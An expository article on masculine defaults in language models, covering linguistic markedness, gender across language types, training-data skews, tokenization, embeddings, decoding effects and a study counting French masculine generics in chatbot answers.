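# Masculine defaults in language models: how they arise, how they are measured and whether they do harm

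## What it means for the masculine to be the unmarked form

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and much current translation software, tend to produce masculine forms when nothing in the input calls for them. This tendency is called a masculine default. For example, when they translate a sentence about a receptionist of unspecified gender into Spanish, they usually make the receptionist a man. The habit is much older than the software. In many languages, the masculine names both men and people in general, while the feminine names only women. Linguists call the masculine the unmarked form and the feminine the marked one. Researchers who study gender in language models have adopted these terms, often without specifying which of their several meanings they intend.

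### How a term for sounds came to cover gender

Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a linguist of the Prague School, introduced the idea of marked and unmarked forms in the 1930s to describe pairs of speech sounds in which one member has a property that the other lacks. For example, *d* is voiced (the vocal cords vibrate) and *t* is not. In German, the contrast disappears at the end of a syllable, where only *t* occurs, so *Rad* ("wheel") and *Rat* ("advice") sound the same. This shows that *d* is the marked sound. *The Sense of Grammar* gives the German terms as *merkmalhaft* (roughly, "having a feature") and *merkmallos* ("lacking a feature").

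Roman Jakobson, Trubetzkoy's colleague, extended the idea to grammar and vocabulary in 1932. One of his examples was the Russian for "donkey". *Oslíca* means a female donkey, while *osël* is the ordinary word and doesn't specify sex, so it can be used for any donkey. Haspelmath (2006), in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, a survey and critique of the idea, explains that the opposite of "female" in such a pair is "unspecified" rather than "male". The word means "male" only in context, as when someone asks whether an animal is an *oslíca* and is told that no, it is an *osël*.

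Jakobson thought the pattern reached well beyond language. Wurzel's *On Markedness* opens with a letter Jakobson wrote to Trubetzkoy in 1930 about the Chekists, the Soviet secret police. They presumed that everyone belonged to the White Guard, the enemies of the revolution, and demanded proof of the contrary in each case. Jakobson remarked that Soviet allegiance was the marked element there. Masculine generics rest on a similar presumption, since a writer who means women has to say so every time.

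### Longer, narrower, rarer

The word has since spread through every branch of linguistics, and Haspelmath counts twelve senses of it, three of which matter for gender. A marked form can be longer than its partner, as *lioness* is longer than *lion*. It can be narrower in meaning, because *lioness* fits only females while *lion* fits the whole species. It can also be rarer in texts, as *poetess* is rarer than *poet*. When a form has all three properties, they are easy to mistake for one.

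Being masculine does not by itself make a word unmarked, and a word can be broader in meaning without being simpler in form. Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, class French *directeur* and *directrice* as a symmetrical pair, unlike *poète* and *poétesse*, where the feminine is the masculine plus an ending. Yet *directeurs* can name a mixed group of directors and *directrices* cannot. Haspelmath gives examples in which the male term is the marked one. English speakers add *male* to *nurse* to specify a man. *Cow* is the female term, but it is more frequent than *bull*, and a field of cows may well include a bull.

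What an unmarked term covers also varies, because most such terms have two readings, which Lindemann calls general and narrow in *Markedness in Gendered Speech*. *Lions* has the general reading in "There are 1,905 lions in Southeast Angola", which counts animals of both sexes, so replacing it with *lionesses* would change the meaning. *Actor* has both readings. The Screen Actors Guild represents film actors of both sexes, but the Oscar for Best Supporting Actor goes to a man. *Prince* has only the narrow reading. Speakers disagree more about *actor* than about *lion* or *prince*, and Lindemann gives this variation as a reason some people avoid *actress* altogether.

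The feminine word in a pair often changes in meaning as well. A governess is not a female governor, and a mistress is not simply a female master. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016) gives an example from Polish, in which a *sekretarka* is a personal assistant, while the masculine *sekretarz* can also mean a high government official.

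Haspelmath used several tests to see how broadly the first word applies in a set of such pairs. The results of three of these tests for four of the pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Can the first word refer to one particular female? | Can "I'm looking for a …" include females? | Can its plural name a mixed group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lion / lioness* | yes | yes | yes |
| German *Arzt / Ärztin* (doctor) | no | yes | yes |
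| Spanish *padre / madre* (father, mother) | no | no | yes |
| *king / queen* | no | no | no |

A language may accept the masculine for a group, or for nobody in particular, but reject it for a specific woman. A German speaker looking for an *Arzt* (doctor) may be content with a woman, but after seeing her will say *Ärztin*. A Spanish speaker can call a mother and father *padres* (parents), but cannot call the mother a *padre* (father). Saying only that the masculine is unmarked in German and Spanish leaves out these differences. They also mean that the usual defence of a masculine translation, "that is just the generic", does not always hold.

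### Haspelmath's case against the term

Haspelmath concludes from this untidiness that linguists should give up the word "markedness", because it bundles separate phenomena and explains none of them. Frequency of use is the main explanation in grammar and vocabulary. People shorten what they say often, and they build names for rarer things out of the names of common ones. For example, English speakers usually call a hen's egg just an *egg* but call an ostrich's an *ostrich egg*. *Priestess* and *male nurse* likewise add a suffix or a word for the less expected sex.

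The best evidence comes from cases where the marked and unmarked terms have switched. In several Mayan languages of Chiapas, Mexico, *čih* meant "deer". When Europeans brought sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". As sheep became more important than deer, plain *čih* came to mean "sheep", and Tzotzil speakers who want to make clear that they mean a deer now say "wild *čih*". The terms switched because people's need to mention each animal had changed, while the animals themselves had stayed the same.

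Haspelmath accepts that being unmarked makes a word somewhat more frequent, because it fits more contexts, but he argues that this effect is too small to explain the differences. We ask how long a rope is, for example, whether it is long or short. In the counts he cites, *long* is twice as frequent as *short*, and *deep* is more than six times as frequent as *shallow*, which is far more than questions beginning "how long" or "how deep" could account for. He adds that what matters is how often people mention something in speech and writing, not how common it is in the world. Dogs appear much more often than beetles in English texts, though the world has many more beetles. For gender, this means that the number of women in an occupation need not match how often people write about them.

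Frequency convincingly explains differences in length, but it explains the generic use of the masculine less completely. Haspelmath acknowledges that frequency does not directly settle which form a language uses when it drops a contrast. Some languages use the masculine for a person of unknown sex, but Jarawara, spoken in the Brazilian Amazon, uses the feminine. Part of the remaining explanation is that grammarians and teachers made the generic masculine the correct form in some languages. Gygax and colleagues report that French grammarians of the seventeenth century promoted the masculine as the dominant gender because they thought men nobler, at a time when writers still commonly used pairs such as *les auteurs et autrices*. In English, nineteenth-century grammarians condemned singular *they*, which writers had used for centuries, and favoured *he*. German grammars began to present masculine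 nouns as generic only in the twentieth century.

The term "markedness" is still used despite Haspelmath's proposal to drop it. *Explaining grammatical coding asymmetries* repeats that markedness cannot explain such patterns, but the term does little harm as a label for the asymmetry between an ordinary form and a special one. It becomes a problem when a writer offers it as the cause of that asymmetry.

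### One sentence in three kinds of grammar

How often a speaker has to choose between masculine and feminine depends on the language. Sczesny and colleagues distinguish three types of language. In grammatical-gender languages, such as French, German and Italian, every noun has a gender and other words agree with it. In natural-gender languages, such as English, most nouns for people are neutral but the pronouns are gendered. In genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, neither nouns nor pronouns normally show gender.

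| Language | About a woman | About a man |
|---|---|---|
| French | La voisine est ici. Elle est fatiguée. | Le voisin est ici. Il est fatigué. |
| English | The neighbour is here. She is tired. | The neighbour is here. He is tired. |
| Turkish | Komşu burada. O yorgun. | Komşu burada. O yorgun. |

French shows the neighbour's gender four times, in the article, the noun, the pronoun and the adjective, while English shows it once. The Turkish sentences are identical, because *o* means both "he" and "she". If the writer does not know who the neighbour is, the Turkish sentence needs no change, and an English writer can use *they*. A French writer must either recast the sentence or choose a gender, by convention the masculine.

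Groups raise the same difficulty, even when the writer knows everyone in them. *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (2023) gives the example of "The children are happy", which in Italian is either *i bambini sono contenti* or *le bambine sono contente*. Under the traditional rule, a class of twenty girls and one boy takes the masculine version.

The three types are a simplification. Gygax and colleagues use five, placing Norwegian and Dutch between French and English, and Basque in a class of languages that are genderless apart from a few traces. A language with a genderless grammar can still have gender asymmetries in its vocabulary. Turkish *adam* means both "man" and "human being", and the Finnish word for "lawyer", *lakimies*, ends in the word for "man". But such languages have fewer asymmetries, and a translator working from Turkish or Basque into French constantly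 has to supply a gender that the original doesn't specify.

### Generics, defaults and stereotypes

A masculine generic is a grammatically masculine word that stands for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Examples are German *alle Wähler* ("all voters") and English *he* in "the user … he". This usage is a convention of the language, and experiments are needed to find out whether readers think of women when they encounter it.

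Language models learn this convention along with the rest of the grammar. *FairQE* (2026) describes a system that uses several language-model components to remove gender bias from automatic scores of translation quality. In one example, the system compared two Spanish translations of an English source text that mentioned adventurers without indicating their gender. As with Jakobson's donkey, the component that looks for gender cues found one in the feminine *aventureras* but none in the masculine *aventureros*. The paper attributes this to Spanish using the masculine plural so often for mixed groups that it no longer registers as a cue. The system therefore raised the feminine version's score and left the masculine version's unchanged, which reversed their ranking and increased the bias it was supposed to reduce.

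A masculine default is a model's tendency to produce masculine forms for people across roles, whereas a gender stereotype associates a particular role or trait with one gender, such as nurses with women or mechanics with men. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translation, tested two models on English text that left a person's gender open. Both models mostly made the person masculine in the translation and seldom feminine.

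For a male-dominated job, the masculine default and the stereotype predict the same output. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from September 2025, in which ChatGPT translated an English sentence that refers to a farmer as "she" into Italian and used *il contadino*, a male farmer. A general tendency towards the masculine or a stereotype of farmers as men could have caused the error. To separate the two, researchers need to test occupations that people associate with women.

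The same paper has one. In another sentence a housekeeper is "he", and ChatGPT wrote *la governante*, in the feminine. A masculine default cannot produce that mistake; the association of housekeeping with women can. (The example is a little less clean than it looks. The masculine *il governante* ordinarily means a ruler, so Italian vocabulary pushes towards the feminine too, much as *governor* and *governess* have parted company in English.)

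*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested how fifteen systems translated Basque sentences about people in various occupations into Spanish, and how fourteen of them translated the sentences into French. Basque has neutral pronouns and no grammatical gender, so the sentences did not specify these people's gender. Official figures show that women make up 89.3 per cent of receptionists in the Basque Country, yet the systems used the masculine for about nine in ten receptionists in Spanish, almost nine times the share those figures would predict. A stereotype would have favoured the feminine, so this result reflects a masculine default.

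Housekeepers also came out mostly masculine, although 96.5 per cent of them are women in the same statistics. ChatGPT, by contrast, used the feminine *la governante*, which suggests that the masculine default and the stereotype can both affect a single occupation, and that either may determine the gender. The comparison is loose because the models, languages and sentences all differ.

Murillo and colleagues attribute the masculine preference to the higher frequency and unmarked grammatical status of masculine forms in the training data. If Haspelmath is right, these causes are not independent, because frequency produces much of what people call unmarked status.

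### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(next token | all tokens so far). The software then selects a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A paragraph takes a hundred or more steps. In a language like Italian, a person's gender often appears at an early step because the article comes before the noun, so Manna and colleagues treat *il* or *la* as the first place where gender appears. Once the text contains *la*, feminine continuations become much more probable.

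The model learns these probabilities in training. In pretraining, developers run it on enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and good answers. Afterwards, it tends to carry out a request, where before it might have just continued the text. Manna and colleagues compare three versions of one model at different stages of this training. Llama 2 has had only general pretraining. TowerBase is Llama 2 after more pretraining, on text in single languages and on texts paired with their translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks.

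Pretraining fits a model to how often forms occur and in which contexts, which is what Haspelmath would use in place of markedness. Pretraining involves no rule that the masculine stands for everyone.

### Two kinds of harm

Writers on bias in language technology usually divide its harms into two kinds, following a 2017 lecture by Kate Crawford. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group or from leaving the group out. Allocative harm means giving a group less of some good, such as money, time, jobs or quality of service. According to Manna and colleagues, masculine defaults and stereotypes in translation can lead to both.

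*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists under-representation as a form of representational harm, along with "ex-nomination", which means treating one group as so normal that it needs no name. This definition nearly describes the unmarked masculine. Authors differ, however, on which harms are representational and which are allocative. Manna and colleagues classify the under-representation of women in male-dominated professions as allocative harm. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) finds both kinds of harm when a system offers only one gendered translation although several would be correct, because the choice may reflect a stereotype and the user who needed the other form gets a worse service.

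## How the default passes from text into a model

A model picks up the masculine default from its training text. A tokenizer cuts words into tokens, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a decoding procedure chooses the next token. Any of these steps can strengthen a preference for the masculine, but the best evidence concerns the training text.

### Counting masculine forms

Training text leans more or less towards the masculine depending on which words one counts. English pronouns lean clearly masculine, though the extent varies between datasets. *ROBBIE* (2023), an evaluation of bias in language models, found that "he" pronouns generally appear in more documents than "she" pronouns in the public datasets it covers. The ratio is 3.78 to 1 in Hacker News, a technology news site. In the training data of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, 30 per cent of documents contain "he"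 pronouns and 14 per cent contain "she" pronouns.

The masculine skew in text can disappear when only nouns are counted. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023) counts gendered nouns in a sample of Common Crawl, a public web archive from which developers take much of their training text. In English, feminine nouns made up 0.120 per cent of all words and masculine nouns 0.115 per cent. Feminine nouns were also more common in German, but in Belarusian masculine nouns were nearly four times as common as feminine ones.

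In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) searched about a million sentences of translated text for the German names of forty occupations and found nearly ten masculine forms for every feminine one. Forms with the gender star, such as "Mechaniker\*in", which is meant to cover everyone, appeared seven times. The imbalance is milder in English. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) catalogued English words with gendered prefixes and suffixes, and about a fifth of them were feminine.

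Languages like German use masculine occupational nouns for people in general, so these counts mix male workers with generic uses. The Spanish figures mix the two as well. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo label the nouns and pronouns that refer to people in samples from four collections of Spanish text. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by about four to one in the proceedings of the European Parliament and by five or six to one in news. In the English versions of the same sentences, the ratio ranged from about 1:1 to 3.4:1. Derner and colleagues warn that the two languages are hard to compare because they counted the English with a short list of words such as "he" and "girl". In one English sample of a thousand sentences, that list matched only 16 male words and 15 female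 ones.

They also counted every masculine plural, such as *doctores*, as male, even when the group included women. This is a flaw if the aim is to measure how often Spanish texts mention men. It is the right way to count when explaining a model, because a model learns which form comes next without access to whom the writer had in mind.

None of this shows that a model reproduces the skew in its training text. To check, researchers need both the model and the text, and most companies keep the text secret. OLMo 7B is an exception because its developers also published its training text, a collection called Dolma. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 appeared more often with feminine words than masculine ones.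 The most feminine was "homemaker", at 84.8 per cent, and most occupations had a smaller share of women in the text than in US employment figures.

Thaler and colleagues then had the model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] …". The proportions of women and men in its continuations closely followed those in Dolma, with slightly fewer women. Instruction tuning reduced the skew. A correlation across occupations can't prove that the text caused the model's behaviour, since nobody retrained OLMo on different text. But the model had no other source of information about dental hygienists or roofers, and it's hard to think of another explanation for so close a match.

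### When writers mention gender

Text also differs from the world in what writers leave out. People tend to omit what they think obvious and mention what they find surprising, a tendency called reporting bias. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) gives the standard example that "green banana" tends to be more frequent in text than "yellow banana", although most people think of bananas as yellow. It also gives a pair of photo captions, one describing "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl", which suggests that the writer of the first thought being white was too obvious to mention.

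They treat such captions as a case of markedness. In 20 billion words of English news, they found that writers also specify race more often for women. "Asian" came before "woman" almost three times as often as before "man", relative to how often each noun occurred. "White" was the exception, with a slightly higher rate for men.

If writers treat gender like the colour of bananas and mention it only when it is unexpected, they should write "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but otherwise just "carpenter" and "nurse". Early counts seemed to fit this pattern. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets* (2020) reports that "female" appeared before the names of occupations 2.5 times as often as "male", and takes this as a sign that male is the default. But it also notes that writers arguing for equality have reason to write "female" too.

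Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested the idea directly and found little support for it. They took 37 occupations, looked up the share of women in each in US labour statistics, and counted how often "male" or "female" (or a similar adjective) modified the occupation in Wikipedia and in 119 billion words of Reddit. To capture how far a job belongs to one gender, they used the quantity

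1 − H(G | J = j),

where H is the entropy, in bits, of gender G in job j. It is 0 for an evenly split job, about 0.53 for one that is 90 per cent male or 90 per cent female, and 1 for a job that only one gender does. The banana theory predicts more mentions of gender as this number rises. The correlations were 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia, which is close to nothing.

On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often for jobs with a larger share of women, with a correlation of 0.49. This held for "male" as well as "female". "Male nurse" therefore fits the theory that writers mention gender when it is unusual, but "female nurse" is also more common than the theory predicts. Ju and colleagues suggest that people think of women as having a gender in a way that men do not, and that this partly carries over to jobs that women do. Surprise may play a part in particular phrases, but across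 occupations it explains much less than the association between women and gender itself.

Gendered adjectives probably matter less to a model than plain nouns. If a model learned only from the adjectives, a surplus of "female carpenter" over "male carpenter" would teach it that carpenters are women. But most mentions of carpenters have no such adjective, and Thaler and colleagues counted the pronouns in the sentences around those mentions.

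### Feminine words in more pieces

Before a model sees any text, the tokenizer has to cut it up. A common method starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. Frequent words end up as one token, while rarer ones stay in pieces. Suppose that a German tokenizer keeps *Mediziner* (a male doctor) whole and cuts *Medizinerin* (a female doctor) into *Mediziner* and *in*. The model then has to give a high probability to two tokens in succession to write the feminine, and

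P(*Medizinerin*) = P(*Mediziner*) × P(*in* | *Mediziner*).

Both words now begin with the same token, and the woman appears only if the ending follows.

In 2023, Eluz and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether such splitting makes translation models worse at feminine forms. They used two older models, OpusMT and mBART50, translating from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Native speakers supplied masculine and feminine names for the forty occupations. Each test sentence contained a pronoun that showed the person's gender, so every translation had a right answer.

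The first experiment counted the tokens in masculine and feminine forms. Feminine forms had more tokens, and few were a single token. The gap was smaller in Spanish, which often changes the ending (*consejero*, *consejera*) where German adds one.

Next they compared the gap in token count with the gap in translation accuracy. When the feminine form had more tokens than the masculine, the model tended to translate the masculine more accurately, but the correlations were weak (−0.25 for German, −0.21 for Spanish, −0.11 for Hebrew) and none was statistically significant. When the form that went against the stereotype had more tokens, the model translated it less accurately, and these correlations were stronger, at about −0.4 in all three languages.

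In a third analysis, Eluz and colleagues accounted for how often each form occurred. Rare words break into more tokens, and models also translate them badly, so the token count might only reflect rarity. With frequency included, they could no longer detect any relation between the number of tokens and accuracy. This does not show that no relation exists, because they had only 45 to 67 pairs of words per language, and a test of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

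The last experiment was the only one in which they changed something. They trained OpusMT's token representations further on sentences of the form "He is the …" and "She is the …" in equal numbers. They did this once with the original tokenizer and once after adding every occupational form to its vocabulary, so that none would be split. With both changes, the masculine advantage in German fell from 9.6 points to 1.1. Nearly all of that came from the balanced sentences. Keeping the words whole added only a little in German, at a cost in general translation quality, and made the masculine advantage worse in Spanish and Hebrew. (Balanced training also increased the German model's reliance on stereotypes, so a masculine default can shrink while a stereotype grows.)

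Eluz and colleagues concluded that the main cause is how often forms appear in the training text, and that splitting is mostly a symptom of this. They also point to earlier translation systems that work on single characters, and so have no word pieces, yet show similar bias. Companies often publish a tokenizer but not the training text, so the tokenizer can be used to estimate how rare the feminine forms were in that text.

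*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, a later study by Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), makes it harder to dismiss splitting altogether. A tokenizer ranks candidate pieces and admits them up to an arbitrary cutoff, say the first 32,000. Pieces just above and just below the cutoff hardly differ in frequency, but the model receives the first kind whole and the second in parts, so any jump in probability at the cutoff must come from the splitting. The researchers found a jump in every case they examined. In models with 850 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a string of characters was about 2.7 times as probable when the tokenizer kept it whole, and in one small model the factor reached 17.

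Lesci and colleagues did not study gender, and their figure is an average over words near the cutoff, so it can't be applied directly to the odds of *Ärztin*. Their models are tiny by current standards, and the effect was smaller in the larger ones. Still, their result shows that splitting alone can lower a word's probability. Taken together, the two studies suggest that rarity probably accounts for most of the disadvantage and that splitting adds to it by an amount no one has measured for feminine forms.

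Gender-fair wording, which avoids the masculine generic, similarly makes text longer. In *The Lou Dataset* (2024), a German collection for testing text classifiers, naming both genders added an average of 6.6 tokens per passage, and using the gender star added about 3.4. But the number of added tokens had no clear relation to how much the wording changed the classifiers' decisions.

### "Person" and "man"

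Counting gendered forms doesn't show what a model associates with words that have no gender. If writers use "person" or "somebody" in the same contexts as "man", a model would learn to treat these words alike even if "man" and "woman" were equally common.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested this with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 300 of them here, that summarises the company a word keeps. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

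cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for words that occur in identical contexts and 0 for words with unrelated contexts. "Scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher" and 0.036 with "instead". The embeddings came from a 2017 edition of Common Crawl with more than 630 billion words.

Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people in general with 36 words for men and 38 words for women. The general words were closer to the words for men, by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.465). Earlier work had found an effect size of 1.24 for the association of science with men and arts with women. Words for character traits and for things that people do were also closer to words for men, by smaller margins. Words for women were closer to stereotypically feminine traits than to masculine ones, whereas words for men were about equally close to both, as one would expect if men can stand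 for people in general.

The pattern remained when Bailey and colleagues removed words such as "he" and "man" from the list, so it does not arise only because those words are also generic in English. It also remained with a different kind of embedding and in a collection of biomedical text. Frequency could not explain it either, because words for men were not significantly more common than words for women in this text. Balancing the number of "he"s and "she"s in a training set therefore need not remove the default.

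However, removing generic words from a list does not remove generic usage from the text, and Bailey and colleagues accept that centuries of using "he" for everyone may have helped create the association. Their embeddings also give each word one fixed set of numbers, whereas a current language model computes a new representation of "person" in every sentence.

In *Crossing the Gender Binary* (October 2026), Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert hid single words in sentences from 336 works of science fiction and 700 general novels, and had the language model RoBERTa predict each one from the words on either side. When the hidden word was "person" or "people", about half of the predictions were neutral, and masculine predictions were about twice as common as feminine ones (14.9 per cent against 7.5 in general fiction, and 11.4 against 5.1 in science fiction). For a phrase in Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners*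 about the person who invented "brain sockets", RoBERTa's first choice was "man" and none of its top five was feminine, though the inventor in the book is a woman.

The results for gendered words were similarly lopsided. In general fiction, RoBERTa replaced "woman" with a masculine word in 16.8 per cent of cases and "man" with a feminine word in 8.2 per cent. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so these numbers reflect its training text better than they reflect a current chatbot. Some of the hidden "persons" were also presumably men in the story, and the sentence contained clues that they were. The finding that masculine words replaced "person" twice as often as feminine words therefore measures how masculine the contexts of "person" are, which depends on both the default and the other things twentieth-century novelists had men do.

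### Abstract words and ways of talking

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) studied about 100,000 English words and phrases, not just words for people. They measured how masculine or feminine each term's associations were in 12 language models, from older embeddings to recent generative models, and compared this with volunteers' ratings of the term from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). More masculine terms tended to be more abstract. Among verbs of communication, for example, "justify" and "vindicate" leaned male, while "whisper" leaned female.

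The average correlation between masculine association and concreteness was weak, at −0.174, so one measure accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. For single words the correlation was only −0.085, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation, and one of the 12 models showed a slight tendency the other way. Phrases had a stronger correlation, −0.252, but the frequency, length and part of speech of the words in them explained roughly half of it. With 100,000 terms, even a very small correlation is statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that the relation is strong.

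The pattern appeared within 33 of 35 subject areas for single words, and in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian. Guilbeault and Desikan also offer a partial explanation from about 12 million Google images. Searches for abstract words returned faces a little more often than searches for concrete ones, and about two-thirds of all the faces were male, so abstract words return more male faces simply because they return more faces. But the finding is about ideas such as justice, and it held when they excluded nouns for people. It suggests that masculine associations are slightly stronger for general ideas than for particular ones, but it does not show whether a model will assume that a receptionist is a man.

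Some writers use "masculine defaults" in a wider, cultural sense, for settings that reward or simply accept behaviour associated with men. Teleki, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied that sense to speech in *Masculine Defaults via Gendered Discourse in Podcasts and Large Language Models*. They used 15,117 podcast episodes to list the discourse words (small words that manage a conversation) associated with male or with female speakers. They found masculine defaults in podcasts on business, technology and politics, and video games. They also found that an embedding model from OpenAI represented the masculine discourse words more stably than the feminine ones, and they argue that software built on it may therefore work better for men. That would be a masculine default regardless of which pronouns the software produces, but less stable embeddings are not enough to demonstrate that the software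 works worse for women.

### How decoding enlarges a preference

In translation, the model's probabilities also depend on how well it attends to feminine cues in the source, and instruction tuning changes them again. Before drawing from these probabilities, most software adjusts them with a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. For two options with probabilities p and q, this changes the odds from p/q to (p/q)^(1/T).

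Suppose a model translating into Italian gives the masculine article *il* a probability of 70 per cent and the feminine *la* 30 per cent. At a temperature of 1 the odds stay at 7 to 3, and 70 per cent of the translations are masculine. At 0.5 both probabilities are squared, so the odds become 49 to 9 and the masculine share rises to about 84 per cent. If the software always takes the most likely word, which is known as greedy decoding, every translation is masculine.

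| Model's preference (masculine/feminine) | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |

If translation software decodes greedily, always choosing the most probable next word, a user who sees one translation at a time cannot tell whether the model gave the chosen gender a probability of 55% or 100%.

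Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, observed a similar effect in an older German–English system. Where the human translation had "she", the system produced it 35 per cent of the time with random sampling, but only 4 per cent with beam search, which keeps several candidate translations and looks for the most probable. The comparison exaggerates the effect of search, because they trained the beam-search model much less in order to match the two on overall quality. But beam search also moved fully trained models towards the more common gender, which was not always the masculine. In translation into German, it raised the share of *sie*, which is very frequent because it means "they" and "you" as well as "she".

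Greedy decoding favours whichever form is more probable. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5, writing stories about people in 60 occupations, made the main character a woman in 78.6 per cent of stories at a temperature of 1 and in 81.7 per cent with greedy decoding. The overall rise is small because greedy decoding pushes occupations that lean female towards all women and those that lean male towards all men, and the two shifts largely cancel out. The same effect may explain why Thaler and colleagues saw little difference in the overall share of women when they tried four decoding settings on the OLMo base model.

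Che and colleagues found a larger effect in diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. One of these, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and by default keeps the draws it gave the highest probability. If it draws "she" where "he" was more likely, it is more likely to discard the word and draw again later. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, which would reduce the less likely option's chance from 40 per cent to 22 per cent. Raising the temperature barely helps, because the software still rejects the less likely words.

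That rule, too, would favour women wherever the model gave a woman the higher probability, but the order in which LLaDA fills in words did not. LLaDA fills in the most probable words first, and these tended to make a man more likely before any pronoun appeared. In stories for which the model had initially given men and women roughly equal probability, 55 per cent of the main characters were men when it filled in one token per step and 80 per cent when it filled in four, a setting developers use to make it faster. To check that the early words were responsible, Che and colleagues took half-written stories and had the model finish them all in the same random order. The main character was a man in 69 per cent of the stories begun with the most probable words first and in 49 per cent of those begun in random order.

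## Measuring masculine generics in French and other gendered languages

Researchers usually test a model's default by giving it an occupation, the opening of a story or a sentence to translate. Most chatbot requests are about other things, and the answers mention people only in passing. In French, even these passing mentions can be masculine generics. Advice about a medicine mentions *les patients*, and advice about a website mentions *les utilisateurs* ("users"). Both are masculine generics unless they refer only to men.

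In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) gave six models ordinary French requests and counted the masculine generics in the answers.

### Finding the generics

Doyen and Todirascu first needed a list of French nouns for people. The only existing database they knew of had 1,107 entries, so they added nouns from Wiktionary, Wikidata and two lexical databases. The two lexical databases also contained typing errors and words for animals and objects, so they trained three classifiers on about 33,000 words and kept a noun only if all three classed it as human. The finished list has 16,652 nouns. After removing feminine nouns and those with a single form for both genders, they had 5,140 masculine nouns that could serve as generics.

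The form of a noun doesn't show whether it is generic, since *le médecin* may be any doctor or one particular man. They therefore discarded texts that probably concerned a particular person. These were texts with a personal name, with *qui* used to ask "who", or with a word like "my" or "this" in front of a human noun. Some nouns also have meanings that have nothing to do with people. *Facteur* is a postman or a factor, and *navigateur* is a sailor or a web browser. Doyen and Todirascu removed the most misleading nouns by hand and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, check the rest in context. On 500 passages, its labels matched the human ones well, with a kappa of 0.855. (Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The two human annotators reached 0.944 with each other.)

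The prompts came in two groups. The larger had 10,000 prompts with no masculine generic, such as "How do some medications cause weight gain?" and "Can goldfish survive in mint syrup?" The other had 4,556 prompts that contained one, such as a question about how to become a *sauveteur* ("lifeguard"). Doyen and Todirascu kept the groups apart because a model is very likely to repeat a noun from the prompt. The six models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3.

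### Three ratios

Doyen and Todirascu score the wording of an answer with three ratios:

masculine ratio = masculine generics / all human nouns

inclusive ratio = inclusive forms / all human nouns

neutral ratio = neutral nouns / all human nouns

Inclusive forms are pairs such as *il ou elle* ("he or she"), greetings such as *mesdames et messieurs*, nouns with an added feminine ending such as *étudiant·es*, and new pronouns such as *iel*, a French counterpart of singular *they*. The only neutral nouns are *gens* ("people"), *personne* and *individu*, with their plurals.

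Suppose a model answers a question about street parties as follows: *Les habitants et les commerçants préparent la fête avec des bénévoles. Invitez des musicien·nes et prévoyez une chaise par personne.* ("The residents and shopkeepers prepare the party with volunteers. Invite some musicians and allow one chair per person.") Two of the five human nouns, *habitants* and *commerçants*, are masculine generics, so the masculine ratio is 40 per cent. *Musicien·nes* makes the inclusive ratio 20 per cent, and *personne* makes the neutral ratio 20 per cent.

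The three ratios add up to only 80 per cent because *bénévoles* falls into none of the categories. It has the same form for women and men, so it is as neutral as *personne*, but it isn't on the short list of neutral nouns. A model that avoided masculine generics by choosing words like *bénévole* would lower its masculine ratio without raising the other two.

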